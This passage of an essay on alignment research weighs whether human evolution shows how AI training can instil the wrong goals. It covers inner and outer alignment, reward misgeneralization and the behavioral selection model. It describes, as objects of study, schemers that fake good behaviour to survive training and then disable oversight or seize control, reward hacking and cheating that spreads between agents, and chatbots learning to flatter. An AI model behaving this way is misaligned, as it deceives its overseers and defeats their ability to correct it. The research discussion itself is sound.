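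Cannell compares failure in AI to extinction, and by that standard humans have not failed. Soares asks how much of the original target remains among the things people pursue, and finds too little. People do want children, but they weigh this against careers, comfort and much else. Soares therefore doesn't think the size of the human population settles what matters about AI. Soares's more controversial claim is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good.

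### What is missing from AI training

Quintin Pope criticises the comparison between evolution and AI training in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in an AI's abilities that its good behaviour does not keep up with. People who expect one often cite how much human abilities grew in a short span of evolutionary time.

Pope attributes this growth to human culture, which opened a way around a bottleneck between generations. In most species, nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, and only changes in genes reach the next generation. If a human brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years, during which evolution takes one step. Pope estimates that even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than biological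 evolution.

AI training has no such reserve of lost learning. Developers use most of their computing power to train one large network directly, and they do not erase what it has learned after each step. Pope argues that to repeat evolution's leap, they would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more computation than the process supervising it, and let it run unchecked. Pope thinks AI progress could speed up suddenly for another reason, such as AIs doing much of the research on AI. But developers could study that process directly.

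The bottleneck explains a leap in ability. Pope has a separate argument about changes in goals. People keep learning all their lives, and those who grow up today have never lived in the ancestral environment. Pope therefore compares ancient and modern people to two separate training runs of the same system on different data, whereas the analogy treats them as one system that evolution trained in one environment and then released into another.

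Pope's account describes well how people acquire tastes and habits, but a person learning today still starts with the old reward. A child born now finds sugar pleasant because selection acted on that pleasure long before sweet shops existed. Reward misgeneralization can arise this way, when a new learner is trained on an old reward. In CoinRun, by contrast, the researchers moved an already trained agent to new levels. Pope's objection therefore weakens the human case as evidence about how trained networks behave in new situations, but the case is still an example of reward misgeneralization.

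Natural selection and gradient descent also differ in how much information they can store. Natural selection had to fit everything into a genome of about 750 megabytes, which then guided the growth of a brain, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network. The two sides draw opposite conclusions from this difference.

Critics of the analogy think AI is easier to align because a language model can understand a goal before it is trained to pursue it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* notes that early humans would have needed an inborn model of fitness to care about fitness itself, because nothing they saw or heard revealed the existence of DNA. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (2026) points out that a language model can already define inclusive genetic fitness and describe what people want from a companion. It adds that understanding a concept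 does not guarantee acting on it, but argues that later training can largely connect the two.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, think the difference between evolution and gradient descent makes AI harder to align. Our ancestors gained from looking like good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so genes that made people real friends were a simpler solution. Gradient descent can store vast numbers of conversational patterns in a network, so the network can learn to sound friendly without caring about anybody. They compare this to predicting what drunk people will say, which does not require getting drunk.

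Heller and Mohlin's model of deception supports part of this reasoning, since cooperation in the model breaks down when deception becomes too easy. But genome size alone cannot explain why people are sincere. Other animals have genomes too, and Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention lions, which kill other males' cubs.

### Breeding instead of natural selection

*Selective breeding* instead compares AI training to dog breeding, because AI developers, like breeders, choose which behaviour to reward and which situations to create. Over about ten thousand years, people bred wolves into animals with lower levels of stress hormones and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. Breeders wanted good companions and mostly got them, so it would be a mistake to judge dogs by whether they maximize their fitness.

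The analogy with dog breeding is only partly reassuring. *Selective breeding* imagines a superintelligent dog that replaces humanity with owners who play with it more. The dog's love of people would have been a proxy too, selected when real people were the best owners available. Breeding also differs from AI training because breeders have to wait for useful mutations, while gradient descent can correct each parameter after each example.

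Developers control the reward but can still choose the wrong one. If they reward a chatbot for pleasing users, for example, it may learn to flatter. Even with a correct reward, a model can learn the wrong goal, as happened in CoinRun.

The essay ends by warning against too much argument over analogies, since gradient descent has quirks that appear in neither dogs nor people. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* makes this its main objection. It argues that broad comparisons may have been reasonable in 2005, when there was little else to go on, but researchers can now observe how trained systems behave in unfamiliar situations. It compares the evolution argument to estimating the casualties of one war from the average of all wars while ignoring reports from the front. The objection is persuasive for systems that researchers can already test, but weaker for the far more capable AIs that worry Yudkowsky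 and Soares most.

### Which level matches which

The disagreement arises partly because evolution shapes a reward that then trains a brain, while gradient descent changes a policy directly. The evolved-reward simulations include both of evolution's steps, since selection shapes a reward and that reward then trains the agent.

| | Humans | Evolved-reward simulations | Ordinary reinforcement learning |
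|---|---|---|---|
| What shapes the reward | Natural selection | Selection or search, guided by a fitness score | Engineers, sometimes with a model of human judgements |
| What the reward trains | A brain, over a lifetime | A network, over its simulated life | A network, during training |
| What meets the new environment | New brains with the old reward | New learners with the old reward | Usually the trained network itself |

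Hubinger and colleagues compare evolution as a whole to gradient descent, and a human being to a trained network. In both cases, an outer process selects by behaviour and produces an agent with its own goals. Under this mapping, a taste for sugar looks like a failure of inner alignment, because the taste belongs to the agent and differs from what evolution selected for.

A second mapping matches learning in a brain to training a neural network. One answer to CuriousApe11's forum question *Natural selection vs gradient descent* compares evolution to adjusting hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training begins. In this mapping, cultural evolution resembles a change in how engineers produce the training data, and learning from the senses resembles ordinary training. These processes can change behavior in different directions.

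Under this second mapping there are two gaps where things can go wrong:

- The reward can differ from what the outer process selects for. A liking for sugar can differ from fitness, just as a reward for users' approval can differ from what an AI company wants. In AI, this is a failure of outer alignment.
- The learner's goals can differ from its reward. Many people would refuse to have a machine stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains all day, so they are not simply maximizing their inner reward. In AI, this is a failure of inner alignment.

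The simulations of Wang and colleagues and of Metoyer fit the second mapping, because a search chose the reward and learners then pursued it. Metoyer's agents pressed a reset that gave them inner reward without any progress on the task. If an engineer had written that reward by hand, this would be a failure of outer alignment. The result is closer to the human taste for sugar than to CoinRun, where the reward was right but the agent learned to pursue something else. Evolved rewards model the human case well, but they provide little direct evidence about inner alignment in networks that gradient descent trains on a fixed reward.

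### What social preferences add

Writers who use the evolution argument usually cite sugar and contraception, two cases in which an invention separated a pleasure from its old effect on fitness. Unlike the effect of sweets on health, the value of a social preference depends on other people's preferences, so the preference can become harmful without any new technology. In the earlier models, a cooperative agent did well among its own kind but lost out as soon as its partners were defectors.

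Unlike a sweet tooth, concern for others is also something designers might want an AI to have. But the evidence that it fails in people is weaker than it is for a sweet tooth. Human generosity to anonymous strangers may be a misfire, as the mismatch hypothesis holds, but nobody has shown that such generosity lowers fitness outside the laboratory.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has used another social motive, the reluctance to kill, to ask how much the human case adds to the argument. People who attacked others at random were often killed or ostracized, and most people now find it very hard to commit murder, even when they would gain from it. The reluctance has carried over to modern life fairly well, but it gives way when the incentives are strong enough, a few people hardly feel it, and it weakens when the method is unlike anything our ancestors had, such as a drone strike. Garfinkel gives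 this record about a B−. These flaws might arise because killing sometimes did raise fitness, in which case selection favored only a limited reluctance, and people have kept it quite faithfully.

Garfinkel also doubts that people's lack of interest in fitness is a bad sign. People who cared only about fitness would probably be more worrying, because they would be kind only as long as it helped them reproduce. Similarly, an AI that cared only about its reward might stop helping once helping no longer brought reward.

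One reply is that the general argument does not depend on the human case. Training requires certain behaviour in certain situations, but many goals would lead to that behaviour, and training does not determine which of them an AI will have. Human evolution adds little for anyone who accepts this, but it is still a useful counterexample to the assumption that the simplest goal consistent with training will be the intended one.

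### Kindness as a product of the failure

If evolution had produced people who cared only about fitness, they would not have valued love or friendship for their own sake. Some researchers conclude that a mismatch between what selection favors and what the resulting minds want need not be a disaster, since human values are only known to have arisen through such a mismatch. Perhaps they could arise the same way in an AI.

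Yudkowsky and Soares agree that human kindness is a by-product of selection for something else, and they value it no less for that. But they do not expect AI training to produce kindness by a similar accident. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, they suggest that our ancestors learned to predict one another by using their own brains as a model. This modelling was not fully separate from their own feelings, so people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain or body, so it has to learn to predict people without using itself as a model. They also suspect that human kindness depended on culture. For example, they credit Christian universalism, the belief that all people are equal before God, with a role in ending slavery.

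They admit that the real story is probably more complicated, and the account of empathy is largely a guess. Their point about targets does not depend on that account. Human values look like a success only because people judge them by human values, so we should not expect AI training to arrive at the same ones.

The earlier models and simulations complicate both positions. In them, concern for others usually evolved because it raised fitness, through visible preferences, assortative matching or long partnerships. Kindness therefore did not begin as a failure, although it may have become one towards strangers. A simple form of kindness can also evolve without the history of primates. Wang and colleagues evolved a population of small neural networks in which a player's reward rose with other players' rewards. But those networks had only a handful of parameters and their rewards came from apples,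 so the result is far from human compassion. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that training AIs in imitation tribes would work, because they think even rerunning evolution from jellyfish would almost certainly give a different result.

### The behavioral selection model

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a way to reason about an AI's motives without relying on human evolution. Their behavioral selection model treats an AI as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations inside it that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes lead training to strengthen it, and this strengthening is the model's counterpart to fitness. For example, if a robot earns reward for picking up litter, training strengthens whatever computation made it reach for the litter.

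To predict which motives will do well, one draws a diagram of causes and effects. In the main example, an AI that writes code gets reward for each test its code passes, plus a score from a second model that judges its work:

actions → tests passed and judge's score → reward → influence after training → long-term effects on the world

An AI can aim at any point along this chain and still act in ways that bring high reward. Three kinds of motive can all reach the maximum:

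| Motive | What the AI pursues | Why it does well in training | What it may do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over the AI's later behaviour | It aims at selection itself or at a close cause of it | Keep following whatever now brings reward or influence |
| Schemer | Something that influence makes possible, such as long-term power | It has to survive training to get what it wants | Disable oversight or try to take control |
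| Kludge of proxies | A mixture of things that lead to reward, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge | The mixture adds up to high reward on the training tasks | Anything from behaving as before to seeking power, depending on the mixture |

People are mostly kludges in this sense, with separate desires for food, status and company. The calculating and generous agents in the discussion of one-shot games show the same ambiguity.

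The motive that developers want often doesn't earn the most reward. If one of the tests is wrong, as in Vaid's experiments, an AI that wants to write correct code fails that test and loses reward, while an AI that wants to pass tests passes it. A flawed reward therefore selects against the intended motive, although training may still produce that motive for other reasons.

Developers can sometimes distinguish motives that usually produce similar behaviour by openly offering an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that seeks reward should accept, even if its developers will then retrain it. A schemer, which seeks lasting influence, should refuse to avoid revealing its motive. Developers who reject AIs that fail such tests add a new selection pressure, which removes simple reward-seekers but may favour competent schemers, since they try to pass.

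Selection is only one influence on how a model turns out. Language models keep many habits from their early training on human text, and some never discover a form of cheating that training would have rewarded. A single general motive might take fewer parameters to store than a long list of proxies, which would favour fitness-seekers and schemers, but proxies are quicker to act on because they require no reasoning about how to be selected. There are also many more long-term goals that would lead to scheming than there are forms of fitness-seeking, though this means little without knowing which goals a network is likely to learn.

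The model makes the fourth premise of the evolution argument more precise by specifying what training selects and how. It supports the conclusion that good behaviour in training is compatible with very different motives, but it does not show that scheming is likely.

In a 2026 clarification, Mallen said that the model leaves out reflection, an AI's thinking about what it wants, which might be the main cause of the AI's motives. A person may give up a strong urge after deciding that it conflicts with other values, and selection in the ancestral environment does not explain that decision well. The order of events in training can also matter. If an AI gets caught cheating a few times early on, it may never try subtler cheating that would have earned more reward.

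Mallen also expects culture to change AI motives after training, as it has changed human ones, especially if AIs gain better memory, communicate more with one another and control their own learning. For example, if many copies of an AI read and write the same store of notes, ideas that lead the copies to repeat them could spread through it. The cheating that spread among Vaid's agents through shared records is a simple version of this. Mallen and Shlegeris sketched one way to include cultural change in the model but called such discussions speculative.
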